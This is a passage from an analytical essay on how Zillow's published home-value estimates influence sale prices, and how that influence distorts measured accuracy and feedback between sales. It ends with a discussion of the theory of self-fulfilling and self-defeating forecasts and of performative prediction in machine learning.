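Even a small influence on prices matters when the measured error is below 2 percent. If off-market estimates are typically off by 8.2 percent and 15 percent of that error passes through to sale prices, the estimates typically move those prices by about 1.2 percent. An on-market estimate that predicted every sale price perfectly would still typically miss by that much the price the home would have sold for if no estimate had been published.

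The house in the earlier example would have sold for $400,000 without its $440,000 estimate. Suppose the owner lists it at $412,000, the estimate is updated to $409,000, and the house sells for $406,000. The on-market error is $3,000, or less than 1 percent, but the updated estimate is $9,000 above the $400,000 the house would have sold for otherwise. The first estimate raised the list price, the updated estimate and the sale price, so comparing the updated estimate with the sale price does not measure the increase they share.

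### Zillow and Redfin in King County

Zillow's own comparison with Redfin shows how much the ranking of two models can depend on whether their estimates are made before or after a home is listed. Redfin had commissioned a test that scored only estimates made after listing. Zillow objected that testers normally use estimates made before listing, and it scored both kinds for homes in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. It recovered Redfin's earlier estimates from a search engine's stored copies of old pages.

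Before listing, the median error was 7.8 percent for the Zestimate and 9.1 percent for Redfin. After listing, the Zestimate's error fell to 4.1 percent and Redfin's to 2.7 percent. The initial list price alone had an error of 3.6 percent, so after listing the Zestimate was slightly less accurate than the asking price. The second comparison covered only about 400 homes, so the half-point difference between the Zestimate and the list price could be partly chance.

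Influence might also have contributed to Zillow's lead before listing. If the Zestimate had a pass-through of 0.15 and Redfin's estimate had none, a Zestimate with a counterfactual error of 9.2 percent would have had a measured error of 7.8 percent. That would account for Zillow's whole lead, even if its model was no better than Redfin's.

The real effect was probably smaller. Some people also looked at Redfin's estimates, and the two companies probably made many of the same mistakes, since both relied on sales of comparable homes. When a Zestimate pulls a price toward a mistake that Redfin also made, Redfin's score improves too.

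The comparison also casts further doubt on a pass-through of 0.69. At that level, the Zestimates in King County could have been off by about 25 percent, with sale prices moving most of the way toward them. Redfin's estimates would then have had to share most of Zillow's errors to come within 9.1 percent of those prices.

Redfin's error after listing was low largely because its estimates used the list price directly. That method occasionally goes badly wrong, as it did with the mistyped $129.9 million listing in South Carolina. Such a mistake barely affects the median error, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the median no more than any other large error.

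### Zillow's changing use of the list price

In 2017, when Zillow still used the list price only as a hint for choosing among smaller models, it said better facts about the home were a main reason its estimates improved after listing. If Zillow was right, better facts alone can remove much of the error. But the list price also reflects many of those facts, because an agent who has seen the new kitchen will account for it in the price. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of better facts from the effect of the list price.

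By August 2018, Zillow was describing a larger role for the list price. A spokeswoman told Inman that Zillow sometimes changed an estimate in response to the list price when "we think that the listing agent has information that we don't". In other cases, Zillow moved the estimate further down the page or added a warning that it might be missing something. She said such adjustments were rare and followed a "sliding scale", but did not explain how it worked.

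When Zillow made the list price a direct input to its algorithm in June 2019, it announced that the error for listed homes was now below 2 percent (Zillow, 2019). The list price may not account for all of the improvement, since the same update added other new data. In a separate announcement, Zillow explained that the listing data helped the algorithm detect "what the homeowner believes their home is worth".

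Fu and colleagues found the same dependence in their snapshots of Zillow's pages. The average ratio of the estimate to the list price jumped as soon as owners listed their homes, and the two numbers stayed closer together afterward.

Zillow still acknowledges using listing data to calculate the Zestimate. *Influencing your Zestimate* includes the listing price and days on the market among the estimate's inputs. Zillow's accuracy page describes listing data more generally as providing "valuable signals" about the eventual sale price.

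After a home has been listed for a year, Zillow goes back to valuing it as if it were off the market, even if the house hasn't changed. Zillow warns that the estimate may then be very different from the list price. If it also leaves these homes out of its on-market test, the published error rate will exclude some of the homes with the least realistic list prices.

### The list price as a baseline

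Anyone can forecast the sale price of a listed home by copying the asking price. Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024) quotes Zillow data showing that the typical home sold for 99.8 percent of its list price in September 2024. Individual homes can sell for much more or less, but an estimate for a listed home should at least be more accurate than the asking price.

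Zillow used to publish the comparison. Zillow's *Putting Accuracy in Context* covered 296,473 sales from the spring of 2012, and a later Zillow article with the same title covered nearly two million sales from 2016. The median errors were:

| Forecast | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Zestimate at the time of listing | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| First list price | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Last Zestimate before the sale | 6.3% | 3.6% |
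| Last list price before the sale | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The list price was more accurate than the Zestimate in every comparison. The Zestimate has improved a lot since then, but Zillow's 2025 accuracy tables do not include the list price, so the Zestimate's 1.83 percent error is hard to judge. If the last list price were still off by 2.7 percent, the Zestimate would remove about a third of that error, but if list prices were now off by only 1.8 percent, it would not improve on them.

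Influence also makes the list price look more accurate. The list price is an offer to sell, so a home listed for too little may sell at that price, and nobody learns that it could have sold for more. A home listed for too much will stay on the market until the seller cuts the price. Zillow found that more than 8 percent of homes in the 2012 data sold for exactly their first list price, while 0.15 percent sold for exactly the Zestimate.

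To reduce this problem, Zillow looked separately at homes that sold below their first list price, which made up 68 percent of sales in 2016. For these homes, the error of the first list price rose from 4.2 to 5.8 percent, while the Zestimate's error was almost unchanged at 7.8 percent. Zillow was right to allow for the list price's effect on the sale price. The same reasoning applies to the Zestimate, although its effect is weaker.

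Comparing an estimate with the list price is therefore a necessary test, but it can't show whether the estimate predicted the sale price or moved it. Suppose the estimate for a listed home is 5 percent above the asking price. With a pass-through of 0.08 from estimate to sale price, buyers will pay about 0.4 percent more than they otherwise would. Across many sales, the estimate will appear to contain information that the list price lacks, even if all it did was influence what buyers paid.

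Professional testers have tried another way to deal with the list price. Kennedy (2023), in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, describes how his company, AVMetrics, tests valuation software for lenders. Every quarter it sends software companies between 750,000 and 1.2 million properties that have just sold, without the sale prices, and the companies return their valuations within 48 hours. Kennedy found that some models relied too heavily on list prices, so AVMetrics introduced a test that withholds them. Most of the software companies accept this test as fairer.

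A blind test, which hides the asking price from the software, gives a better idea of how well a model can value a home by itself. However, the sale price may still reflect a published estimate that the seller and buyer saw months earlier.

### Earlier estimates as a benchmark

Zillow also uses its estimates to judge whether people sold their homes for enough. Its *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (May 2026) analyzed sales from 2023 to 2025. The expected price of each home was its Zestimate three months before the sale, adjusted for later price changes in its ZIP code. Zillow sensibly excluded homes already listed at that point, which kept their current list prices out of the benchmark.

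Zillow then divided each sale price by the expected price and compared the median ratios for different kinds of sales. Homes that never appeared on a multiple listing service typically sold for 1.3 percent less than publicly listed ones, a loss of about $4,230. Sellers whose agent also represented the buyer lost about $2,165 per home.

Pass-through makes such losses smaller than they would be without published estimates. At a pass-through of 0.15, a home that would have sold for 10 percent less than its estimate sells for 8.5 percent less. This could happen if, for example, a seller turns down a low private offer after seeing a higher number on Zillow. If pass-through is the same for public and private sales, the measured loss of 1.3 percent would have been about 1.5 percent without the estimates at a pass-through of 0.15, and about 4.2 percent at 0.69. The 1.3 percent could still correctly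 measure what sellers lose in a market where the estimates exist.

The hidden part may be largest for cheap homes. Zillow found a loss of 2.2 percent in the lower price tier, where Malik and Manzoor also found the greatest reliance on estimates.

The comparison is less reliable if people use estimates differently in private sales. Suppose that, without the estimates' influence, the homes in both groups would have sold for 5 percent less than their estimates, and that private selling did no harm. With a pass-through of 0.15 in public sales and 0.05 in private ones, public sellers would get 95.75 percent of the estimate and private sellers 95.25 percent. Zillow would find a loss of half a percentage point that private selling did not cause. If the homes were worth 5 percent more than their estimates, the same difference in pass-through would make private selling look beneficial. Half a point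 is well below 1.3 percent, but on a $440,000 home it is about as large as the reported loss from sharing an agent.

Ordinary errors in the estimates are probably a bigger problem. An owner may sell privately because the house needs repairs and she doesn't want dozens of buyers walking through it. If Zillow's records don't show its condition, the Zestimate will be too high and the sale will look like a bad deal. Zillow included off-market sales only if the home had an earlier sale on a listing service, so that it could verify the property details. Those records can confirm the number of bedrooms but may not show that the roof has started to leak since the last sale. At a pass-through of 0.15, influence would hide 15 percent of such an error, and Zillow would count the other 85 percent as a cost of selling privately.

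## How sales feed the next estimate

When a home sells, its price becomes data for the next round of estimates, so a mistake in one estimate can spread to other homes. If only about 15 percent of an error passes through to sale prices, such mistakes should fade within a few rounds of sales. One model predicts that people will come to trust the estimates more, which would make the mistakes last much longer.

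### From one sale to its neighbors

Zillow displays a few recent sales of similar homes on each home's page. Malik and Manzoor studied how these sales affect the estimate, using 1,346 homes in three ZIP codes in the Pittsburgh area. The similar homes had usually sold less than a year earlier, were within two kilometers, and had between half and twice the floor area. Their average sale price alone accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in the estimates.

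That could happen simply because similar homes have similar values, so the researchers compared homes whose set of displayed sales had changed with similar homes whose set had not. For example, a new sale might be just under two kilometers from one house and just over two kilometers from the house next door. When the average price of the displayed sales rose by 1 percent, the estimate rose by 0.66 to 0.83 percent.

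Malik and Manzoor conclude that when a home sells for $10,000 more, the estimates of about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more each. The $2,000 figure looks slightly too high. If the average covers four or five sales, an extra $10,000 on one of them raises the average by $2,000 to $2,500, which would raise each estimate by about $1,300 to $2,100.

Listings affect other homes' estimates in the same way. In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues found that a home served as a comparison for as many as 150 others after it was listed, up from a handful before.

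A mistake in one sale price can affect 25 or 150 estimates without growing, because each estimate averages several sales and affects a sale price only when that home sells. Suppose every sale price in a neighborhood is 10 percent too high and the estimates rise by the full 10 percent. With a pass-through of 0.15, the next round of sale prices will be 1.5 percent too high, and the round after that about 0.2 percent too high.

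### A simulated 20 percent error

Fu and colleagues tested this with a simulation of 10,000 comparable homes. Without estimates, each home would be listed at 102 and sell for 100. About five homes come on the market each week. The estimate for every off-market home is the average of the previous week's sale prices and list prices, with the list prices scaled down to the level of sale prices.

For the first 20 weeks, the estimates are correct and prices remain stable. The researchers then raise the estimates by 20 percent on average and follow the market for another 80 weeks. List and sale prices jump, fall back quickly, and return to normal after about 60 weeks. When they instead raise one week's sale prices by 20 percent, the effect disappears after about 20 weeks. Random errors that average zero have no significant effect on average prices.

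Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this. Each step passes on less than the full error, and averaging across many homes dilutes individual mistakes. However, the simulation leaves out an important link. Its formula for the sale price is

sale price = 100 + 0.081 × (updated estimate − 100)

The list price does not appear in the formula. It can affect the sale price only indirectly, through the updated estimate. Yet in the researchers' own regression, a 1 percent higher list price goes with a 0.939 percent higher sale price. Adding this link makes a large difference to a home whose estimate is 20 percent too high:

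| Step | As simulated | With the list price included |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before listing | 120 | 120 |
| List price | 116.7 | 116.7 |
| Updated estimate | 128.3 | 128.3 |
| Sale price | 102.3 | 115.8 |

The error would still fade, but more slowly. If list and sale prices counted equally in the next estimate, about 42 percent of the error would remain after one round in the simulation as published, and about 75 percent with the missing link added. The error would fall below a twentieth of its original size after four rounds in the first case and eleven in the second. The second case probably overstates how long the error lasts, because the 0.939 is not a purely causal effect.

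The updated estimate in the table also probably moves in the wrong direction. The seller asks 116.7, which is less than the estimate of 120, yet the estimate rises to 128.3 instead of moving toward the asking price. This happens because the simulation adds 0.565 of the increase in the list price to an estimate that is already too high. Most of that 0.565 comes from a relationship between estimates and list prices that was already 0.539 the day before listing. The flaw exaggerates the error but barely affects the sale price, because buyers respond so weakly to the updated estimate.

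The separate effects must also add up to less than one for errors to shrink. If the estimate's effect on sale prices were 0.9 through the list price and another 0.2 through buyers' bids, each would be below one, but errors would grow because the total would be 1.1. Including the missing link, the total here is about 0.8, so the researchers' main conclusion still holds.

Individual mistakes probably matter more in real neighborhoods than among 10,000 interchangeable homes. Zillow may use hundreds of comparable homes, but the Pittsburgh results suggest that a few recent sales account for most of the estimate. If one of five sales is 20 percent too high, the average is 4 percent too high.

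Zillow's practices may limit the damage. Its estimates disappeared more often when they had been far from the eventual list price, and prices recovered faster when Fu and colleagues added a similar rule to the simulation. Fu and colleagues also note that the real algorithm uses sales from a longer period, perhaps six months, which makes it less sensitive to one bad week. However, the bad week then stays in the data for longer.

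### The Covid test

Fu and colleagues then looked for lasting disturbances in real prices. They used homes that were listed in the month before the United States declared a Covid emergency on March 13, 2020, and sold afterward. The sellers had set their asking prices before the declaration, so the ratio of sale price to list price showed how demand had changed in each ZIP code.

The researchers adjusted this ratio for the features of the homes and ZIP codes, and subtracted the same measure for 2019. They classified a ZIP code as having a positive shock if the result was above one percentage point and a negative shock if it was below minus one. They then compared later listings in the two groups. If the feedback loop preserved the shocks, the groups should have stayed apart or moved further apart.

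The table shows how much higher estimates and prices were in the positive group, in percent:

| Homes listed in 2020 | Estimate before listing | List price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| May–June | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| July–August | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| September–October | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| November–December | 4.0 | 2.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant after August. The decline is clearest in sale prices, where the gap fell from 4.7 percent in May and June to none by the end of the year. It is much less convincing in the estimates, where the gap was still 4.0 percent in the last period and lost significance partly because the margin of error had grown to about six percentage points. But the estimates' gap was already 2.9 percent just before the shock, also within the margin of error, so little of the shock's effect may have remained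 by the last period.

The test is good evidence against a loop that locks in large price differences, but it is not sensitive enough to detect a weak one. With a pass-through of 0.15, a 5 percent gap would shrink to less than 1 percent in the next round of sales, well within the margins of error. A temporary change in demand would fade even if nobody used Zillow.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may include lasting changes in what buyers want, such as a preference for less crowded areas. They argue that this makes the fading more impressive, since lasting changes would have kept the groups apart. This is fair, but it doesn't apply to tastes that changed for only a few months.

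### A model in which errors only raise prices

The Covid test compares two groups of ZIP codes, so it would also miss any effect that raised prices equally in both. Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) propose such an effect in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*. In their model, overestimates and underestimates both push prices up.

The model assumes a lasting seller's market in which every home sells for the estimate or for what its owner knows it is worth, whichever is higher. A house worth $400,000 sells for $440,000 if that is its estimate. If its estimate is $360,000, it still sells for $400,000 because bidders who tour it can see its value. The two estimates average $400,000, but the two sale prices average $420,000.

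The mistakes then raise the estimates of neighboring homes in two ways. When the house with the low estimate sells for more than predicted, the software wrongly treats the difference as a rise in the location's value and raises the estimates nearby. When the house with the high estimate sells for exactly that amount, the software detects no error. But the neighbors know the house was worth less, so they conclude that prices have risen and ask more for their own homes. Those homes then sell for more than predicted, so the software raises its estimates for the area.

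Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million homes, each sold every five and a half years on average. Prices rose faster when the estimates were less accurate and when each sale affected a wider area. They also tested publishing estimates only for owners who agreed. When just 1 percent agreed, inflation was much lower, but it continued because the software still misinterpreted the sales of homes it had undervalued.

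The argument depends mostly on the false assumption that homes never sell below their estimates. The house in Carmichael, California, went under contract for about $45,000 less than its original Zestimate. Malik and Manzoor's data also contradict this assumption. If the overvalued homes in their study had sold at their estimates and the undervalued ones at their true values, sale prices would have differed by about 7.1 percent instead of 2.2 percent.

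A milder version is more plausible, because sellers seem to follow high estimates more closely than low ones. Suppose pass-through is 0.2 for estimates that are 10 percent too high and 0.1 for those that are 10 percent too low. Sale prices will then be 2 percent too high in the first case and 1 percent too low in the second, or 0.5 percent too high on average. If the software learns from these sales, its next estimates will also be slightly high, but prices will level off at about 0.6 percent above normal.

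So unequal responses can raise prices once without causing permanent inflation. In Silaghi and colleagues' model, inflation is permanent because the software never corrects its valuation of a building and owners revise their beliefs about the market only upward. They partly wanted to explain 12 years of rising American house prices that coincided with Zillow's prominence, but that timing is weak evidence because many other things affect house prices.

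Silaghi and colleagues also criticize earlier research by Fu, Jin and Liu for assuming that errors in opposite directions cancel out and for using a shock from outside the loop. Both criticisms are reasonable. A change in demand during a pandemic is quite different from a mistake by Zillow, but once it affects sale prices, it should enter the estimates in much the same way.

### When trust feeds on itself

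The simulations so far keep people's reliance on the estimates fixed. But in Malik and Manzoor's model, people rely on the estimate more when its measured error is small, and this added reliance reduces the measured error further.

Let a be the weight people give the estimate, which is also the pass-through. The model sets it by comparing the accuracy of the two sources of information:

a = variance of people's own errors ÷ (variance of people's own errors + measured variance of the estimate's errors)

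If the two variances are equal, people give the estimate half the weight. Once they do, the measured variance falls by a factor of (1 − a)², for the reasons given in the last section. Let R be the measured variance before anyone sees the estimates, divided by the variance of people's own errors. Leaving out a very small term, reliance in the next round is

next a = 1 ÷ (1 + R(1 − a)²)

Starting from no reliance, the first five rounds look like this:

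| Round | R = 6 | R = 4 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Eventually | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Reliance stops changing when a = 1 or when R × a(1 − a) = 1. The first is always possible, because if everyone pays the published estimate, its measured error is zero, which seems to justify complete trust. The second requires R to be at least 4, because a(1 − a) is never more than a quarter.

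When R is 6, the second equation has two solutions, 0.21 and 0.79. The lower one is stable, so reliance returns to 0.21 after a small disturbance. The higher one is a tipping point. If a very successful advertising campaign, for example, pushed reliance above 0.79, reliance would keep rising to 1.

Malik and Manzoor give an example with million-dollar homes, where the estimate's measured error is initially $20,000 and people's own error is $10,000. Squaring these errors gives the variances, so R is 4. Reliance settles at 0.5, and the measured error falls to $10,000 even though the true error is still about $18,700. They say reliance stopped there because the initial error was large, but R = 4 is exactly on the threshold, and with an initial error of $19,900, reliance would eventually have reached 1.

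A more accurate algorithm has a lower R, so in this model improving the algorithm can make the market rely on it completely. Sellers' and buyers' own knowledge then no longer affects prices, and the algorithm can no longer learn from it.

### A sign error in the derivation

Malik and Manzoor also claim that influence always makes the algorithm's true error larger. This claim depends on an apparent mistake in their algebra. Part of the algorithm's error comes from luck in the past sales it learns from. They correctly multiply this part by (1 − a)², which equals 1 − a(2 − a), so greater reliance should reduce it. In the next step they change the minus sign to a plus sign, which makes greater reliance appear to increase it.

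With the sign corrected, the claim no longer follows. Greater reliance makes sale prices less noisy, which gives the algorithm slightly better data. The other main results still hold, because the mistaken term is divided by the number of comparable sales and so has little effect on them. Measured error falls as reliance rises, complete reliance is always an equilibrium, and the threshold is very close to R = 4.

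A better argument that influence harms accuracy is that comparable homes in this model share the same estimate, and therefore some of the same mistake. The derivation treats the errors in their estimates as independent, so that they mostly average out. If each sale price includes a share *a* of the common mistake, so do the average and the next estimate.

With a pass-through of 0.15, 15 percent of a shared mistake remains after one round. At 0.5, half remains. With complete reliance, all of it remains, because each sale repeats the estimate. The estimates would then stop reflecting changes in buyers' tastes and gradually drift away from what people would otherwise pay. Malik and Manzoor describe prices in this situation as "entirely random", which could become true in the long run but not immediately.

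The two papers' conclusions are compatible. Fu and colleagues follow a single shock while people's response to the estimates stays the same, and the shock fades because people respond only partly. Malik and Manzoor study how that response might grow, which would make mistakes fade more slowly. They still expect a mistake about a single home to fade, because sellers have other information, and they do not predict a market-wide bubble.

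### Why reliance has stayed low

The basic model does not fit Zillow well. If estimates and people's own valuations were equally accurate, R would be about 1.2, and reliance should have climbed to 1. Yet Malik and Manzoor found a pass-through of only 0.15 at least 13 years after Zillow launched the Zestimate.

A stable reliance of 0.15 would require an R of about 7.8. Zillow's measured error for off-market homes is about 7 percent, so people's own valuations would typically have to be off by only about 3 percent. That is hard to believe, since the older valuation studies found larger errors.

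More likely, many people ignore the estimate or give it less weight than the formula does. Malik and Manzoor allow for this by multiplying the formula for a by a number between 0 and 1 that represents trust and adoption. If estimates and private valuations are equally accurate, a multiplier of about 0.28 produces the observed reliance of 0.15. Feedback then raises reliance only slightly, from 0.13 to 0.15.

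The evidence described earlier on how people form their trust is mixed. People respond less to estimates after visible mistakes nearby, which supports the idea that a better record increases trust. But sellers respond slightly more to estimates with wider ranges, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

People could also learn about the feedback and judge the estimate by its true error instead of its measured error. With R at 2, reliance would then settle at about 0.35 instead of rising to 1. The estimate would still influence them, but their trust would no longer grow just because prices had moved toward it.

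The model also assumes that the platform does nothing about its misleadingly small measured error. Zillow may have addressed this error in June 2021, when it introduced its current algorithm. Malik and Manzoor compared the three months before the change with the three months after. The average width of the displayed ranges increased from 22.7 to 24.7 percent, although the average error fell from 4.36 to 3.41 percent. They suggest that the earlier ranges had been too narrow and that Zillow corrected them. This is plausible, but the new algorithm may just have calculated the ranges differently.

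Finally, sellers get information from outside Zillow. An owner whose home is badly overpriced will eventually notice that nobody wants to buy it. Malik and Manzoor expect this to happen in small parts of the market, such as mid-sized homes in one Austin neighborhood where a dozen homes happened to sell for too much. Prices there might stay too high until homes stopped selling and people stopped trusting the estimates. In their simulations, the algorithm's overconfidence builds up and collapses in cycles, and the cycles are more severe when 90 percent of people use the estimates than when 40 percent do.

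Wider use could therefore have a disproportionate effect. If estimates and private valuations are equally accurate, reliance settles at about 0.24 when the multiplier is 0.4 and at about 0.89 when it is 0.9. After five rounds of sales, less than a thousandth of a shared mistake would remain in the first case and more than half in the second.

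## What counts as an accurate forecast when forecasts have effects

The usual way to test a forecast is to compare it with what happened. This works well for an eclipse, which a forecast can't affect, but if everyone paid exactly what Zillow estimated for a home, even absurd estimates would pass. Another test compares the forecast with what would have happened if it had not been published. A third test is whether the forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. Different forecasts can score best on different tests.

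Suppose an app forecasts how many people will visit a beach on Saturday, and some people stay home when they expect a crowd. Without a forecast, 800 people would come. If the app publishes a forecast of z visitors, the number who come is

p = 900 − 0.5z

| Forecast | Visitors | Measured error | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 0 | 200 |
| 700 | 550 | 150 | 100 |
| 800 | 500 | 300 | 0 |

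The forecast of 800 correctly describes how many people want to go to the beach, but publishing it keeps 300 of them away. The forecast of 600 is the fixed point, meaning that 600 people come when it is published. The manager who schedules the lifeguards needs to know that 600 people will come, while a town considering a second beach needs to know that 800 would like to.

### When a fixed point exists

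The beach formula is a straight line, p = c + bz, where p is the outcome after a forecast of z, b is the pass-through, and c is the outcome after a forecast of zero. Setting p equal to z gives the fixed point, c ÷ (1 − b). The measured error of any other forecast is its distance from the fixed point multiplied by 1 − b. For a self-defeating forecast, b is negative, so 1 − b is more than 1.

The table shows what happens if the app starts with a forecast of 610 and then always forecasts the previous Saturday's attendance:

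| Response | Fixed point | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1,500 − 1.5z | 600 | 610, 585, 623, 566 |
| p = 900 − 0.5z | 600 | 610, 595, 603, 599 |
| p = 300 + 0.5z | 600 | 610, 605, 603, 601 |
| p = z | every number | 610, 610, 610, 610 |
| p = −300 + 1.5z | 600 | 610, 615, 623, 634 |

When b is 1 and c is zero, every forecast comes true. If b is still 1 but c is 50, attendance is 50 higher than the forecast, so no forecast is right unless the beach's capacity limits attendance. If the beach holds only 1,000 people, a forecast of 1,000 is correct.

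In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate article about election forecasts, proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, but the case of a single number is simple. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote. The real share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 percent or higher than a forecast of 100 percent. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the real share starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Without a jump, the two must be equal at some point.

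Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem was a reply to Morgenstern, who had argued that a forecaster who allows for people's reactions faces an endless regress, because people will react to the corrected forecast too. The philosopher Roger Buck later argued that correct public forecasts are possible if these corrections converge. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) answered that Buck had misunderstood the theorem, which concerns whether a correct forecast exists, not whether repeated correction will find it. For example, if a forecast of z leads to an outcome of p = 1,500 − 1.5z, a forecast of 600 is correct, but a forecaster who starts at 610 and keeps replacing the forecast with the outcome it would produce will move further from 600 each time.

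Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative. The exceptions arise when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above one half. The example assumes that distancing always prevents the wave and that the wave always comes without it. A forecast above one half is therefore wrong because no wave follows, and a forecast of one half or less is wrong because a wave is then certain.

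The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, a wave if officials do nothing and no wave if they act. Both are correct whatever the officials decide. Boeken and colleagues show that such forecasts work when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and nothing else distorts the link between the condition and the outcome.

Zillow could forecast a home's sale price for each possible list price. But its estimate would still influence the sale price, because it seems to affect buyers' bids directly. A new kitchen can also raise both the list price and the sale price. Nobody could check the forecasts for list prices that the seller did not choose.

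### Finding a fixed point

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, this requires knowing how people form their expectations, including how far they believe the forecast. In the beach example, if half of the potential visitors ignore the app, the response becomes p = 850 − 0.25z, and the fixed point rises from 600 to 680.

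Whether a correct public forecast exists can also depend on the data the forecaster uses. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in an otherwise well-behaved model economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera is more optimistic about some situations. His model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If there are enough hermits and people learn from their mistakes, a forecaster who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, without knowing how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is credibility. A forecast that everyone believes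 can come true even if the forecaster could not have made a correct one privately.

Juan Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives a more general solution for events that recur many times. The forecaster doesn't need to know how people respond to forecasts, even if a small change in the forecast can sharply change their response. The goal is calibration, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Perdomo's method can also achieve this within many chosen groups, such as older patients or students with low grades.

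The method keeps running totals of past errors for each group. Before each new event, it picks a forecast that stops the totals from growing much, whatever the outcome. At the end, the forecaster saves all the forecasting rules it used and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

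A forecaster can get around the jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. In the Covid example, the forecaster could flip a coin to decide whether to publish a figure just below or just above 50 percent. Officials would then act about half the time, so a wave would come about half the time and the forecasts would be calibrated. But they would give almost no information about the virus, so calibration is a weak standard by itself.

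### Fixed points for home values

For homes, the three standards agree on the best estimate but differ on how bad every other estimate is. In the weighted average from earlier, p = (1 − a)v + az, the only fixed point when a is below 1 is v, the price the home would sell for without a published estimate. An estimate equal to v therefore meets all three standards, and Zillow would aim for it whichever one it adopted.

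As a approaches 1, every estimate scores well, and the sales data reveal less and less about v. An analyst who knows a can work backward from a sale:

v = (p − az) ÷ (1 − a)

But dividing by 1 − a also magnifies the luck in each sale. To estimate v as precisely as before, the analyst needs 1 ÷ (1 − a)² times as many sales of similar homes. This is about 1.4 times as many at a pass-through of 0.15, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. At 1, the sale price is the estimate plus luck and doesn't depend on v, so the analyst can't estimate v from any number of sales.

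*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves a similar result for ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated frequency, like the ones Zillow displays around its estimates. The data needed grows roughly as 1 ÷ (1 − L)², where L measures how strongly the forecasts influence outcomes. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee ranges that are both reliable and narrow enough to be informative.

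Uncertainty about the pass-through, a, is a more immediate problem. A house with a published estimate of $440,000 that sells for $406,000 would have sold for $400,000 without the estimate if a is 0.15, but for only about $327,000 if a is 0.7.

The formula also assumes that publishing an estimate equal to v leaves the price unchanged. This may be false if seeing any estimate makes sellers more patient, as the *Marketing Science* study of the Zestimate found. Suppose that publishing v raises the price by $2,000. The fixed point is $2,000 ÷ (1 − a) above v, or about $2,400 when the pass-through a is 0.15 and $6,700 when it is 0.7. No estimate can then match both the actual price and v, the price without a published estimate.

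### Stable and optimal models

Most research in machine learning concerns models that make many forecasts and learn from the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper that is also called *Performative Prediction*, defined two different goals for such a model. Both use its performative risk, which is its average loss on the outcomes that occur while it is in use:

PR(θ) = average of loss(outcome, θ), with outcomes drawn from D(θ)

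θ stands for the model's internal settings, and D(θ) is the mix of cases and outcomes that results from using the model with those settings. The loss could be squared error. In an ordinary statistical problem, D is the same for every model, but here changing θ changes both the forecasts and the outcomes.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the outcomes that occurred while it was in use. Retraining a stable model on those outcomes produces the same model, so stability is the counterpart of a fixed point.

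Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose that the coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50 percent, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance:

| Model | Forecast | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

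The optimal model exaggerates the chance of heads by 7.5 percentage points. The exaggeration makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict, which reduces the model's expected error by more than the exaggeration adds. The term "optimal" is therefore misleading for anyone who wants to know the real chance.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, compares the problem to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how others will respond. Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models must be close together when the forecasts have little influence and the loss function is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasizes that the two can be far apart in other cases, and develops methods for finding the optimal model directly, which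 makes sense for a company that wants to keep its own losses down.

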